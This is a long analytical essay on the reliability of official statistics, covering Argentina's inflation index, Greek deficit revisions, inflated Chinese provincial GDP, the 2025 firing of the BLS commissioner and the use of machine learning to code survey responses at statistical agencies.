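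Cavallo could expose the false index because shops have to show their prices to customers. Anyone can check a price, and software can collect thousands a day from another country. He could also use the official weights, and he tracked a type of product that hardly changes, so he made no adjustments for quality. His method would work much less well for an AI subscription, because a government that wanted to report low inflation could exaggerate how much the service had improved, and no one could detect this from the posted price.

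Output is harder to check, because the sales and cost data behind GDP are mostly confidential. Outsiders can look for inconsistencies, such as Argentina's GDP deflator diverging from its consumer prices. They would still struggle to prove falsification when two legitimate methods can give growth of 3 percent and nearly 7 percent for the same year.

Job counts fall somewhere in between. Private payroll records offer a check, but ADP's clients are not typical of American employers, and a government could blame any moderate gap on that difference. Unemployment is harder still to check, because usually only surveys record whether people have looked for work.

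A false jobs figure as extreme as Argentina's inflation rate would probably be detected quickly, but a modest one might not be. Suppose an official added 50,000 jobs to the reported US payroll gain every month. Each addition would be well within the survey's margin of error of 122,000. After a year the total would be 600,000 jobs too high, and the annual benchmark revision would remove the excess. But a correction of that size would not prove tampering, because the revision for March 2025 was 862,000 jobs with no evidence of manipulation.

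## Greek deficits and Chinese provincial output: statistics used as targets

Argentina's officials falsified inflation to hide bad news. Greek and Chinese officials had a more specific motive, because they were judged by the figures they supplied. To adopt the euro, a country must have a budget deficit of no more than 3 percent of GDP, and it is supposed to stay within that limit afterward. In China, local officials' careers depended partly on how fast their area's economy grew.

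Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Under this law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. This can happen even when the figure is accurate. A mayor who builds an unneeded bridge does raise GDP, because construction counts as output, though falsifying the report would cost less than building the bridge.

Who is tempted to misreport depends on how the reward is set. Under a 3 percent deficit limit, a country at 3.2 percent gains a great deal by hiding 0.3 points, while a country at 2 percent gains nothing. A contest for promotion tempts everyone in it. If two mayors want the same post and both their cities grew 8 percent, one can win by reporting 9, and the other must then exaggerate too or lose. Proposals to start new benefits or taxes once AI has eliminated a set number of jobs would create a fixed limit like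 the one Greece faced.

### The Greek deficit of 2009

Greece joined the euro in 2001 after reporting a deficit of 1.8 percent of GDP for 1999. In 2004 Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, reviewed the figures and put the 1999 deficit at 3.4 percent. The lower figure had helped Greece qualify for the euro, and Greece kept the currency after the revision.

The second scandal came five years later, in October 2009, when a newly elected government raised the forecast for that year's deficit from 3.7 to 12.5 percent of GDP, as EUobserver reported. Eurostat publicly declined to vouch for the Greek data. In a January 2010 report, the European Commission accused the Greek authorities of "deliberate misreporting of figures". Revisions continued through 2010.

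| When | Who gave the figure | 2009 deficit, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2009 | Outgoing government's forecast | 3.7% |
| October 2009 | New government's forecast | 12.5% |
| Early 2010 | Greek government's estimate | 12.7% |
| April 2010 | Eurostat | 13.6% |
| November 2010 | Eurostat, from revised Greek data | 15.4% |

The news agency MNI (2010) reported the last two figures. Part of the increase was real. The first figure was only a forecast, and the Council of the European Union (2010) found that the government had overspent and collected too little revenue. The public wage bill alone exceeded its target by about 0.7 percent of GDP.

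A deficit also depends on which organizations count as part of the government. Suppose a country with a GDP of 1,000 has a budget deficit of 30, or 3 percent. Its state railway loses another 20 and covers the loss with a bank loan. If statisticians count the railway as an ordinary company, the country just meets the limit. If they count it as part of the government, the deficit is 5 percent. European rules count a state-controlled body as part of the government when its sales cover less than half its costs. Part of the November 2010 increase came from applying that rule to Greek public enterprises.

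### Andreas Georgiou's figures

Andreas Georgiou, a statistics expert from the IMF, produced the November revision. A law passed in March 2010 had taken the statistics service out of the finance ministry and made it an independent authority, ELSTAT, and Georgiou became its president that August. He sent the revised deficits for 2006 to 2009 to Eurostat without asking ELSTAT's board to approve them.

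Eurostat checked and accepted both the numbers and the method, according to The Economist's *Significant figure*. Greece's government and creditors were still using the method when the article was written in 2018. Courthouse News reported that the European Commission had full confidence in ELSTAT's data for 2010 to 2015.

Government borrowing offers a rough check that does not depend on Eurostat, because a government that spends more than it collects usually borrows the difference. Miranda Xafa points out in *The Georgiou case is still ongoing* that the Greek state's net borrowing from capital markets in 2009 matched the deficit Georgiou calculated, at about 15 percent of GDP. Critics who think the deficit was much smaller have to explain where the money went. Xafa, a former IMF official, strongly supports Georgiou, but her argument is a good one. The check cannot confirm the deficit to within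 a few tenths of a point, because governments also borrow to build up cash or buy assets.

### Fifteen years in court

Georgiou's opponents accused him of inflating the deficit so that foreign lenders could impose austerity. The timing is strong evidence against this. Greece agreed its first bailout in May 2010, three months before Georgiou took over, and Eurostat had already put the deficit at 13.6 percent. About 85 percent of the increase in the estimate from 3.7 to 15.4 percent came before his revision.

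The accusation suited politicians anyway. Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, writes that it united the center-right New Democracy and the radical-left SYRIZA, the parties that governed Greece for most of the period. If the deficit was fabricated, neither party had to defend the policies that led to it.

The authorities opened a criminal investigation in September 2011. The most serious charge, that Georgiou had harmed the state by inflating the deficit, carried a possible life sentence. Judges cleared him of it three times, the last in 2019. The Supreme Court had overturned the first two decisions.

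A separate charge of breach of duty concerned the missing board vote. A court acquitted him in 2016, but an appeals court retried him in 2017, convicted him and gave him a suspended two-year sentence (Amstat News, the magazine of the American Statistical Association, 2023). His lawyer compared this to being tried for a fatal car crash and convicted of failing to renew a driver's license. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018.

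The conviction contradicted the European code of practice for statistics, which gives the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for methods and publication. The rule matters here because board members who can vote on a deficit figure can choose the one they prefer.

Georgiou had asked the Greek judges to seek an interpretation of the code from the EU's Court of Justice. In *Case of Georgiou v. Greece* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial because its Supreme Court had ignored this request without giving reasons. The European court did not rule on the deficit. The Greek government challenged the judgment in June 2023 and withdrew the challenge in July, according to Amstat News. In May 2023, the Supreme Court had annulled a ruling against Georgiou for "simple slander", which in Greece can cover true statements that damage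 someone's reputation.

The Supreme Court agreed in 2025 to reopen the breach-of-duty case. A deputy prosecutor then proposed annulling the conviction, arguing that the earlier court had misread the European code. The Supreme Court annulled it in September 2026 (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni*, 2026).

Georgiou won, but what he went through could easily deter the next statistician who finds an unwelcome number. Writing about the case in Amstat News in November 2026, the statistician James Cochran argued that institutions should protect integrity so that it does not require heroism. Greek law had already made ELSTAT independent, but prosecutors still pursued Georgiou, its president, for how he used that independence.

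### Chinese provinces that all beat the average

China's national growth is the average of its provinces' growth, weighted by their size, so the provinces cannot all grow faster than the country. Yet ChinaFile's *Damned Lies, Statistics, and China* (2014) noted that they often reported doing so.

China's local governments collected most of the data behind GDP, and their superiors rewarded them for meeting growth and investment targets. The National Bureau of Statistics knew that local governments exaggerated but had no power over them. It used their data and adjusted the total downward. According to NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*, the local figures added up to 5 to 6 percent more than national GDP between 2003 and 2016.

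If local officials exaggerated output by 5 percent every year, measured growth would still be correct, because both years' output would be raised in the same proportion. Growth is overstated only if they exaggerate more each year and Beijing's correction does not keep up. In this invented example, Beijing always assumes that local figures are 5 percent too high.

| | True output | Sum of local reports | National figure after the correction |
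|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| Year 2 | 106 | 115 | 109.5 |

True growth is 6 percent and official growth is 9.5 percent. The gap between the local and national figures is 5 percent in both years, so an outsider who looks only at that gap sees nothing wrong.

### What tax records show about Chinese growth

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) concluded in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* that something like this had happened. They traced the gap between local and national output to industry, then re-estimated GDP using records of value-added tax, which firms pay on roughly the difference between their sales and their purchases. That difference is close to a firm's contribution to GDP, so tax receipts and industrial output should grow at similar rates if tax rates and enforcement do not change. If reported output grows 10 percent and receipts grow 6 percent,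 somebody has probably exaggerated output. Receipts are also harder to fake, because an official who reports more tax normally has to produce the money.

As a second check, the economists estimated local GDP from indicators that local governments were less likely to manipulate. They found that Beijing's corrections had been about right until 2008 and too small afterward. By their estimate, growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than the official rate, and investment's share of output in 2016 was about 7 points lower. At growth rates of around 8 percent, an error of that size over eight years would mean the economy was about 12 percent smaller than the published figures show. An earlier version of the paper estimated that official growth was overstated by 1.8 points a year from 2010 to 2016.

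The method's main weakness is that tax receipts can also change when tax policy does. In 2009, for example, China began to let firms nationwide deduct the tax they paid on machinery. Unless researchers allow for such changes correctly, a tax cut looks like slow growth. The other indicators reduce this risk but do not remove it.

Other economists have defended the national figures. John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel compared Chinese data with trading partners' records of their exports to China, which Chinese officials cannot alter. They found that official GDP tracked the economy's ups and downs better after 2008. This is compatible with the forensic study, since a series can rise and fall at the right times and still be too high throughout. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin disagree with the forensic study more directly. They used satellite images of lights at night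 to decide how much weight to give other indicators, and concluded in 2017 that true growth had probably been no lower than the official rate and may often have been higher.

The disagreement is partly about which indicators to trust. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. Analysts built a "Premier Li index" from these, which ING (2019) describes as a popular supplement to the official data. The index works best for an economy of factories and mines. As people spend more on restaurants, software and health care, output can grow quickly while electricity use and rail freight do not, so the index can make accurate GDP figures look inflated.

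The evidence that local officials exaggerated output is strong, because the local and national totals cannot both be right. The estimate of 1.7 points is much less certain.

### Confessions and a central takeover

Some local governments admitted the falsification. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a northeastern industrial province, told its legislature that officials there had faked fiscal data from 2011 to 2014. A year later Inner Mongolia admitted that about 40 percent of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. The Binhai district of Tianjin lowered its 2016 GDP figure by about a third.

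These confessions came partly from self-interest. New leaders could blame their predecessors, and a lower starting point made their own growth look better. Exaggeration had also begun to lose provinces money, since a province that reports high revenue has a weaker claim to funds from Beijing.

When officials stop inflating output figures, the correction can itself distort reported growth. If true output is 100 in both years and a province reports 120 and then 100, its output appears to have fallen 17 percent. Liaoning reported that its economy shrank 2.5 percent in 2016, and outsiders could not tell how much of the fall was a recession and how much came from officials exaggerating less.

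In 2012 Beijing had tried to bypass local officials by having larger firms file their data online directly with the national bureau. Inner Mongolia still reported false figures for 2016, so direct filing was not enough. Starting with the 2019 figures, the bureau took over calculating provincial GDP. After a national economic census, it also revised the 2018 figures, cutting Tianjin's output by nearly 30 percent and Shandong's by about 13 percent while raising that of some other provinces.

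The provincial figures now add up to roughly the national total. This is an improvement, but the match is weak evidence of accuracy because the same office produces both numbers. When local officials did their own calculations, users could at least see from the gap between the two totals that something was wrong.

The takeover has not ended the falsification. Wei (2026), in *Just how far are China’s local officials going in falsifying performance data?*, described new cases that came to light during a party campaign to give officials a "correct view of political performance". Il Post's *Quanto fidarsi, e non fidarsi, dei dati economici della Cina* (2026) counted three scandals over inflated growth, and noted that the central government plays a part as well as the provinces. The central government's own growth target for 2024 was "around 5 percent", and the bureau reported growth of 5.0 percent.

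### The suspended youth unemployment rate

In June 2023, the unemployment rate for Chinese city residents aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3 percent, after three months of record highs. On August 15 the national statistics bureau stopped publishing the rate, as Gordon (2023) reported in Fortune. The bureau said its labor force statistics needed improvement, and that it wanted to study whether to count students looking for a job before graduation as unemployed. *NBS suspends release of youth unemployment rate* (Cheng, 2023) quotes the bureau's spokesman as saying that China had over 65 million students in this age group.

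Publication resumed in January 2024 with students excluded. The rate for December was 14.9 percent, and the bureau added a separate rate for people aged 25 to 29, which was 6.1 percent. Excluding students could explain the whole improvement. Suppose the labor force includes 100 young people who have left school, 85 with jobs and 15 looking for work, for an unemployment rate of 15 percent. It also includes 20 students, 10 working part-time and 10 looking for work. With the students included, 25 of 120 people are unemployed, or about 21 percent. Excluding them lowers the rate by about six points without anyone finding a job.

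There is a case for the new definition, because a student who wants weekend work is in a very different position from a graduate who cannot find a job. Students made up over 60 percent of the age group, according to Newsday (2024). However, the standard international definition of unemployment makes no exception for them. The bureau could have published both rates or recalculated the old figures. Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024) reported that economists wanted past data on the new basis before judging the December figure.

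The bureau published the new rate when it rose to 18.9 percent in August 2025, which counts somewhat in its favor. But it had changed the method just after a record high and immediately stopped the old series, with no overlap between the two, so users could reasonably suspect a political motive even if the bureau had sound reasons.

### Audits, tax data and central compilation

Eurostat had influence over Greece because it published the Greek deficit under its own name and could refuse to vouch for it, but it used that power late. Until 2010 it depended largely on the data national authorities chose to send. The Commission responded to the Greek scandal by seeking audit powers for Eurostat, which EU governments granted in 2010. In 2011 the EU introduced fines for misreporting debts and deficits. In 2015 Spain became the first country to pay one, nearly €19 million, after the region of Valencia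 had hidden health spending.

Eurostat's auditors could ask to see a Greek hospital's unpaid bills, but no outside body can inspect China's accounts in this way. Tax records, trade partners' data and satellite images require little or no permission to use. They can show that a figure is doubtful but do not provide an agreed replacement, so economists can still disagree about Chinese growth by more than a percentage point a year.

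Central compilation helps when local officials falsify figures and the central government wants accurate ones. But in Greece the national government itself had the motive to understate the deficit, so moving more of the work to Athens would have made matters worse.

Governments can also weaken the motive to distort a figure by making less depend on it. In 2013 the Chinese Communist Party's personnel department told its branches not to judge local leaders by GDP growth alone. Euro members cannot easily do the same with the deficit limit, because the rule needs a number, and officials would have a similar reason to distort any replacement.

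## The dismissal of the US labor statistics commissioner

On August 1, 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, less than a day after the agency released a jobs report. He accused her, without evidence, of faking the numbers. In Greece, by contrast, prosecutors pursued Andreas Georgiou for years over a deficit figure that Eurostat had accepted.

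### The report and the charge

BLS published the July jobs report at 8:30 that morning. *July Employment Report* (Calculated Risk, 2025) reproduces the release, which estimated that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July and that unemployment was 4.2 percent. BLS also cut its estimate of new jobs from 144,000 to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June, a combined reduction of 258,000. The earlier estimates had shown employers adding nearly 150,000 jobs a month, but the new average for May, June and July was 35,000.

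The president replied in two social media posts, quoted in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026). In one he wrote that McEntarfer had "faked the Jobs Numbers before the Election" to help Kamala Harris. As evidence, he said BLS had overstated job growth by 818,000 in March 2024 and by 112,000 in August and September of that year. In the other he wrote that the new figures were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad".

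The dates do not fit the charge that McEntarfer faked figures to help Harris in the election. BLS itself announced both corrections before the vote, the 818,000 in August 2024 and the 112,000 on November 1, four days before the election. An official trying to help Harris could have delayed the November correction by a week. The 818,000 was a preliminary benchmark revision, which BLS later reduced to 598,000. It covered the year to March 2024, and nine of those twelve months had passed before McEntarfer's term began in January 2024.

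The charge about the July report has a similar problem, because under McEntarfer BLS had published first estimates for May and June that made the president's record look much better than it was.

### What a commissioner controls

Career staff collect employers' answers and calculate the jobs figure, and the commissioner is the only political appointee at the agency. Heidi Shierholz, president of the Economic Policy Institute, calls the idea that a commissioner personally produces the numbers "preposterous" in the institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*.

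To falsify the jobs total, a commissioner would have to change employers' answers, change the formulas or overwrite the result, and some of the staff would probably notice any of these. The annual comparison with unemployment insurance tax records could also reveal the false figure. Argentina's government removed the staff who ran its price index before the published figures became inaccurate.

A commissioner influences the agency's methods, its priorities and how it explains its work. A bad one could do serious damage over several years, but could not alone have produced a revision of 258,000 jobs in a month.

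### Why the monthly revisions were large

The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog (2025) attributes monthly revisions to late replies and recalculated seasonal factors. Both seem to have contributed to revisions in 2025.

Edgeworth Economics' *The 258k Employment Revision in the BLS Jobs Report* puts the private-sector revisions at 68,000 jobs for May and 71,000 for June. Government employers, which often reply late to the survey, account for the rest, nearly half of the total, but employ only about one payroll worker in seven.

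Late replies alone probably cannot explain the large cut to the May jobs estimate. According to The Journalist's Resource, BLS first estimated 139,000 new jobs, raised that to 144,000 a month later, then cut it to 19,000. Nearly all of the change came between the second and third estimates, when few new replies normally arrive.

Seasonal adjustment can change an estimate even if no employer changes its answer. Suppose schools and other seasonal employers normally cut 500,000 jobs in a certain month, and this year the unadjusted count falls by 480,000. The adjusted figure is a gain of 20,000. If the next month's data then lead the agency to lower its estimate of the normal fall to 440,000, the adjusted figure becomes a loss of 40,000.

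Bloom and colleagues compared the August 2025 revision with 481 others since 1985 and found it was the 28th largest, so about one release in 17 has had a revision at least that large. The average revision was 79,000 jobs. Payrolls were much smaller in the 1980s, so the 2025 revision was less unusual as a share of employment than its rank suggests.

Edgeworth Economics, a consulting firm, adds that sampling error alone gave July's reported gain of 73,000 jobs a 95 percent range from a loss of 89,500 to a gain of 235,500. It also found the private-sector revisions too small to be statistically significant. That is weak reassurance, because two estimates for the same month rely mostly on the same employers and so should differ less than estimates from two separate samples would.

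The revisions continued after McEntarfer left. BLS lowered its June jobs estimate again, to a loss of 13,000, according to USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst*. On August 7, 2026, it announced the largest downward revisions since those that led to her dismissal, according to Mutikani's (2026) Reuters article *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*.

### Two bad benchmarks in a row

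Five weeks after the firing, BLS published a preliminary benchmark revision that was much larger than the monthly ones.

| Year ending | Preliminary revision | Final revision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 |
| March 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 |
| March 2026 | −79,000 | Due February 2027 |

The error of 862,000 jobs was only 0.5 percent of employment but about half of the reported growth. The National Association of Manufacturers' *U.S. Job Gains Revised Down by Nearly 1 Million* gives the original figure for the year to March 2025 as 1.76 million new jobs. The final revision cut this to about 900,000, or from 147,000 a month to 75,000. Reuters reported that the same update cut job growth for calendar 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

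In its preliminary announcement, BLS named two likely causes. Some businesses had reported fewer workers in their tax filings than in the survey. And businesses that BLS had sampled but that never replied had fewer workers than those that did. The second cause, non-response bias, also undermined Britain's household survey.

At that point, BLS had no estimate of how much its model of business openings and closures had contributed. ABC 17 News reported that economists suspected it had contributed a good deal, because the pandemic and its aftermath had upset the patterns the model relies on. BLS also notes that the model isn't meant to correct other errors, such as sampling error. Fixing the model would therefore not help with businesses that don't reply.

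### What the critics get right

BLS's critics have a stronger case than the one the president made. The benchmark revisions for 2024 and 2025 were both large and downward, which suggests that the method is biased. The model of business openings and closures deserves particular scrutiny because it has accounted for well over half of published payroll gains in recent years. Victoria Bloom, chief economist at NAM, called the 2025 revision "incredibly large", though not unprecedented as a percentage, and said the model was due for improvements.

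The method's bias was a technical failure that favored neither party. It overstated job growth in the last year of the Biden administration and again in the first months of Trump's.

BLS has since changed the model, and the preliminary revision for March 2026 was only 0.1 percent of employment. It implied that gains had averaged only about 11,000 jobs a month over the year, according to 93.5 The Lloyd. Before the revision the average would have been between 17,000 and 18,000, so the revision removed more than a third of the growth. When an economy is adding few jobs, a small error in a survey's estimate of total employment can cause a large error in its estimate of job growth.

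E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation whom Trump later nominated as commissioner, suggested suspending the monthly jobs report and relying on quarterly figures until BLS had fixed its methods. This would mean fewer embarrassing revisions. If BLS had waited for its third estimate, the first figure published for May 2025 would have been the 19,000 it released on August 1.

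Waiting for late replies would delay the figures by two months or more without correcting the larger problem of benchmark errors, which come mostly from firms missing from the survey and from the model that stands in for them. To avoid those errors, BLS would have to wait several months for the tax records. If AI caused a wave of layoffs in the spring, the first official count would then appear in the fall. BLS would give up less by keeping the monthly release and displaying the three-month average and the margin of error as prominently as the headline number.

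### The estimated cost of the firing

Bloom and colleagues tried to put a value on what the firing damaged. They used an event study to compare the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index, which Nicholas Bloom helped to create, just before and just after the firing. The index rises when a larger share of newspaper articles uses terms related to uncertainty about economic policy.

The index averaged 251.2 in the week before August 1 and 378.0 in the week that began that day, a rise of about 50 percent. The researchers chose one-week windows to include every day of the week and to avoid the trade disputes of early and mid-July and the controversy over the Federal Reserve later in August.

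The jobs report came out on the same day as the firing, so some of the rise could have been a reaction to the revisions. Judging by earlier jobs reports, a revision of that size normally goes with a rise of about 3 percent in the index. Removing this left 118.4 points.

Adriana Kugler, a Federal Reserve governor, also announced her resignation that afternoon, so the researchers used counts of news articles to separate the effects of the two events. In the first week of August, 400 articles mentioned McEntarfer and 168 mentioned Kugler, which would attribute 70 percent of the rise to the firing. They preferred a stricter test based on the 253 articles that mentioned uncertainty. Of these, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS, so they attributed 18.6 percent of the rise, or 22.0 points, to the firing.

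They then needed to convert points into dollars. An earlier study by Baker, Bloom and Davis had estimated that a 90-point rise lasting a month reduces industrial production by 1.1 percent. The researchers applied that percentage to GDP and scaled it down from a month to a week:

(22.0 ÷ 90) × 1.1% × (12 ÷ 52) × $31,098 billion ≈ $19.3 billion

BLS's budget was $704 million, so the loss was about $27 for every dollar of budget, which the paper rounds to $25. The same method gives a loss of about 31,000 jobs.

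| Share of the rise attributed to the firing | Points | Lost GDP | Loss per dollar of BLS budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, after allowing for the revisions | 118.4 | $103.9 billion | $148 |
| Articles on McEntarfer as against Kugler | 83.4 | $73.2 billion | $104 |
| Articles on uncertainty that mention McEntarfer or BLS | 22.0 | $19.3 billion | $27 |

The result therefore depends heavily on which articles the researchers count. It also rises from $19.3 billion to $83.6 billion if the uncertainty lasted a month instead of a week.

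Other parts of the calculation could make the estimate too high. The adjustment for the jobs report covers the revisions but not the weak July figure. New tariff rates, set by the White House on July 31, took effect on August 7, so tariffs were in the news all week. Using the share of uncertainty articles that mention BLS removes their effect only roughly. An index that counts newspaper articles will also rise when a firing gets heavy coverage, even if businesses are no less sure of their plans.

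The conversion to dollars is even weaker. Industrial production usually swings more than GDP, and the formula multiplies a percentage by a full year of GDP, as though output stayed lower for a year. The earlier study's estimates also come from periods when uncertainty and output moved together, often because of the same crisis.

Bloom and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because the public lost only some of its trust in BLS and because the agency's data have many uses besides reducing uncertainty. They add that some effects may last, since a firm that drops a research project during an uncertain month may never return to it. These points are fair, though Groshen, who ran BLS from 2013 to 2017, is not a neutral judge of its worth.

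The ratio of $25 to $1 compares the cost of one episode with a year of the agency's budget. It does not imply that another $100 million for BLS would add $2.5 billion to GDP, because the firing was not a budget cut and more money would not have prevented it. The study makes it plausible that attacking a statistical agency costs far more than running one, but it does not support a figure as precise as $25.

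The fall in trust that the NORC surveys recorded between June 2025 and February 2026 is more direct evidence, although the government shutdown happened in the same period.

### The succession

William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, ran BLS for the next year. Trump withdrew Antoni's nomination after some Republicans opposed it. He then chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

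The Senate confirmed Matsumoto on August 7, 2026, by 51 votes to 47. McEntarfer had received 86 votes, including one from JD Vance, now the vice president. But the Senate approved Matsumoto in a single vote with dozens of other nominees, so the count is weak evidence of what senators thought of him.

At his hearing in June, Matsumoto committed to the integrity and independence of BLS and said its decisions should be "driven by science rather than politics". He also promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that BLS would announce it in advance with the research behind it. Outsiders can check whether BLS gives this notice and publishes the research. Groshen told Mutikani that she was much less worried about Matsumoto than about the first nominee.

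Matsumoto has a fixed four-year term, the same legal protection that McEntarfer had when she was dismissed 19 months into hers. His staff may soon have less protection, because the administration plans to reclassify about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy, which would make them easier to fire. Groshen argues that people who produce numbers do not make policy, but fears that the administration will reclassify them anyway.

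### The search for altered data

Nobody has produced evidence that BLS manipulated its data before or after the firing. Since August 2025 the agency has reported job losses in several months, a jump in inflation during the war with Iran, and a benchmark revision that removed more than two-thirds of the job growth it had reported for 2025. Staff frightened into flattering the president would have had the most reason to change these figures.

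The preliminary benchmark for March 2026 is a stronger test. It covers about eight months after the firing and compares the survey with tax filings from almost all employers. If an official had added 50,000 jobs to every monthly report from September, the excess would have reached 350,000 by March. The revision was 79,000. Only a large honest error in the other direction could have reduced such an excess to that size. The test does not cover prices or unemployment, for which BLS has no comparable records.

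Political officials have interfered more openly with methods at the Census Bureau and BEA. In June 2026 the Commerce Department prohibited the two agencies from adding random changes to data. According to the Association of Public Data Users (APDU 2026), this leaves them with only two of the oldest and crudest ways to protect confidentiality. The Census Bureau's leaders think the ban also covers swapping, in which statisticians exchange some records between places. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) reports complaints from data users that the department skipped the public comment and expert review that normally precede such a large change.

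The order changes what the agencies can publish, though it doesn't falsify any data. It does not apply to BLS, which is in the Labor Department, but the White House wants to move BLS to Commerce.

### "Super intelligence" in the survey

On September 29, 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and exempts old rules, contracts and grants. It was a small test of how the statistical agencies respond to an instruction with no statistical purpose.

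They complied within weeks. By October 30, BLS's *Productivity and Super Intelligence* referred to "Super Intelligence (SI), formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence (AI)". A graphic on the page and the titles of earlier publications still used the old term, so BLS described a study called "AI exposure and industry productivity growth" as research on industries with greater "SI exposure". The mixed terminology is awkward for readers but doesn't affect any figures.

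The Census Bureau went further and changed a survey question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that from October 19, the bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked firms about their use of "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI". The bureau attributed the new wording to the president's order. It also replaced the question's examples, which had been technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition, with tasks such as forecasting, pricing and marketing.

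A new name could easily distort the series. Suppose 25 percent of firms use AI, and one in 20 of those firms answers no because the new term sounds like something more advanced. The reported share falls to 23.75 percent, a drop equal to about six weeks of growth at the recent pace. If those firms later get used to the term, adoption will appear to speed up. The new examples could instead raise the reported share by reminding firms of uses they would not have thought of as AI.

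The share of firms using AI was 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the first two with the new one, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by Kent Applied, a consultancy that tracks the survey. In health care, the share fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent, but it had jumped by nearly 3 points in the survey before.

Each firm answers once every twelve weeks, so it is fairer to compare each result with the same panel's result twelve weeks earlier. In the last six surveys with the old wording, the share rose by 1.8 to 3.2 points from the panel's previous round, with an average of 2.5. In the first two with the new wording, it rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points. The new wording has so far caused no visible break, whereas the change of November 2025 added nearly seven points. But the two surveys with the new wording cover only two of the six panels,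 and the effects of the new name and the new examples may have canceled each other out.

The phrase "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence" probably helped, because it made clear to firms that the question had not changed. The question may still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition of super intelligence for Congress. If Congress adopts a narrower definition and the Census Bureau follows it, the share of firms that report using the technology could fall even as they use it more.

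## AI inside the production of statistics

The renaming of AI changed a survey question, and AI also affects how survey answers are turned into published tables. For example, a woman who supervises an insurance company's customer-service chatbot might receive the American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau survey of households, and give her occupation as "AI agent supervisor".

### One answer on its way to a table

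Some forms already use AI while people fill them in. In the 2022 Economic Census, which covers about 8 million business establishments, firms typed a description of their business and chose from the most relevant industry codes offered by software. Wiley (2026), in *2022: A Machine Learning Odyssey*, reports that this cut the number of descriptions staff had to classify by hand from 400,000 to 168,000. A similar tool for products cut the number of product descriptions classified by hand from 1 million to 220,000. Both tools use older kinds of machine learning because they have to respond while the firm waits. *SOCbot* (2026) describes a survey questionnaire in which a language model codes people's occupations.

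On most household surveys, statisticians later turn a respondent's words into a standard occupation code so that they can count that person with similar workers. Agencies have relied on AI for this coding longer than for any other task. Statisticians also edit the data, checking for mistakes and contradictions. BLS at first used its coding software only to review codes, according to *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024).

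If too few people answer a survey, statisticians have to estimate the missing answers. Sawyer's *Bridging Data Gaps* describes a Census Bureau process that uses machine learning to model data across surveys as response rates fall.

Federal staff can also use general-purpose AI tools through USAi, a government platform, according to *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI* (Gerard, 2026). If someone drafts a release with such a tool, an editor who has the table can catch a wrong number fairly easily. Readers who get the figure from a chatbot often never see the table, and a growing share of citizens, journalists and policymakers now get official figures this way, according to the OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026).

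### Coding workplace injuries at BLS

BLS has more than a decade of experience with automatic coding, mostly from its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. Employers describe each case in a few words, for example that a nurse strained her lower back catching a patient who slipped. BLS assigns up to six codes to each report, covering the occupation, the nature of the injury, the body part, the event, and one or two objects that caused it. Staff once read every report and assigned all the codes themselves.

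BLS trained the software on more than a million reports that staff had already coded. The first version was a logistic regression, which learns how strongly each word points to each code. For a new report, it combines these weights into a probability for every possible code and picks the most likely one. It had trouble with context. Oh's example is that "a man fell on a car" and "a car fell on a man" contain the same words but mean different things. A neural network, which processes the words in order and predicts all six codes together, handles this better.

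In *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, Measure (2017) tested both versions on 1,000 reports from 2011. Three BLS experts in different regions coded each report from scratch, and national experts settled their disagreements. The table shows how often each method matched the final codes. The staff codes in the table had already gone through their usual reviews and automatic checks.

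| Code | Staff | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | No model | 85.0% |

The neural network made about 39 percent fewer errors than staff did. Some of the remaining errors cannot be cleanly resolved. For example, the classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics, so a "firefighter/paramedic" could fit either. Any two of the regional experts agreed only 70.4 percent of the time.

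Measure also calculated a score that gives every occupation equal weight, however rare. The neural network scored 56 out of 100 and staff scored 46. The software still did better than staff, but it was much weaker on rare occupations than its overall accuracy implies, and every new occupation starts out rare.

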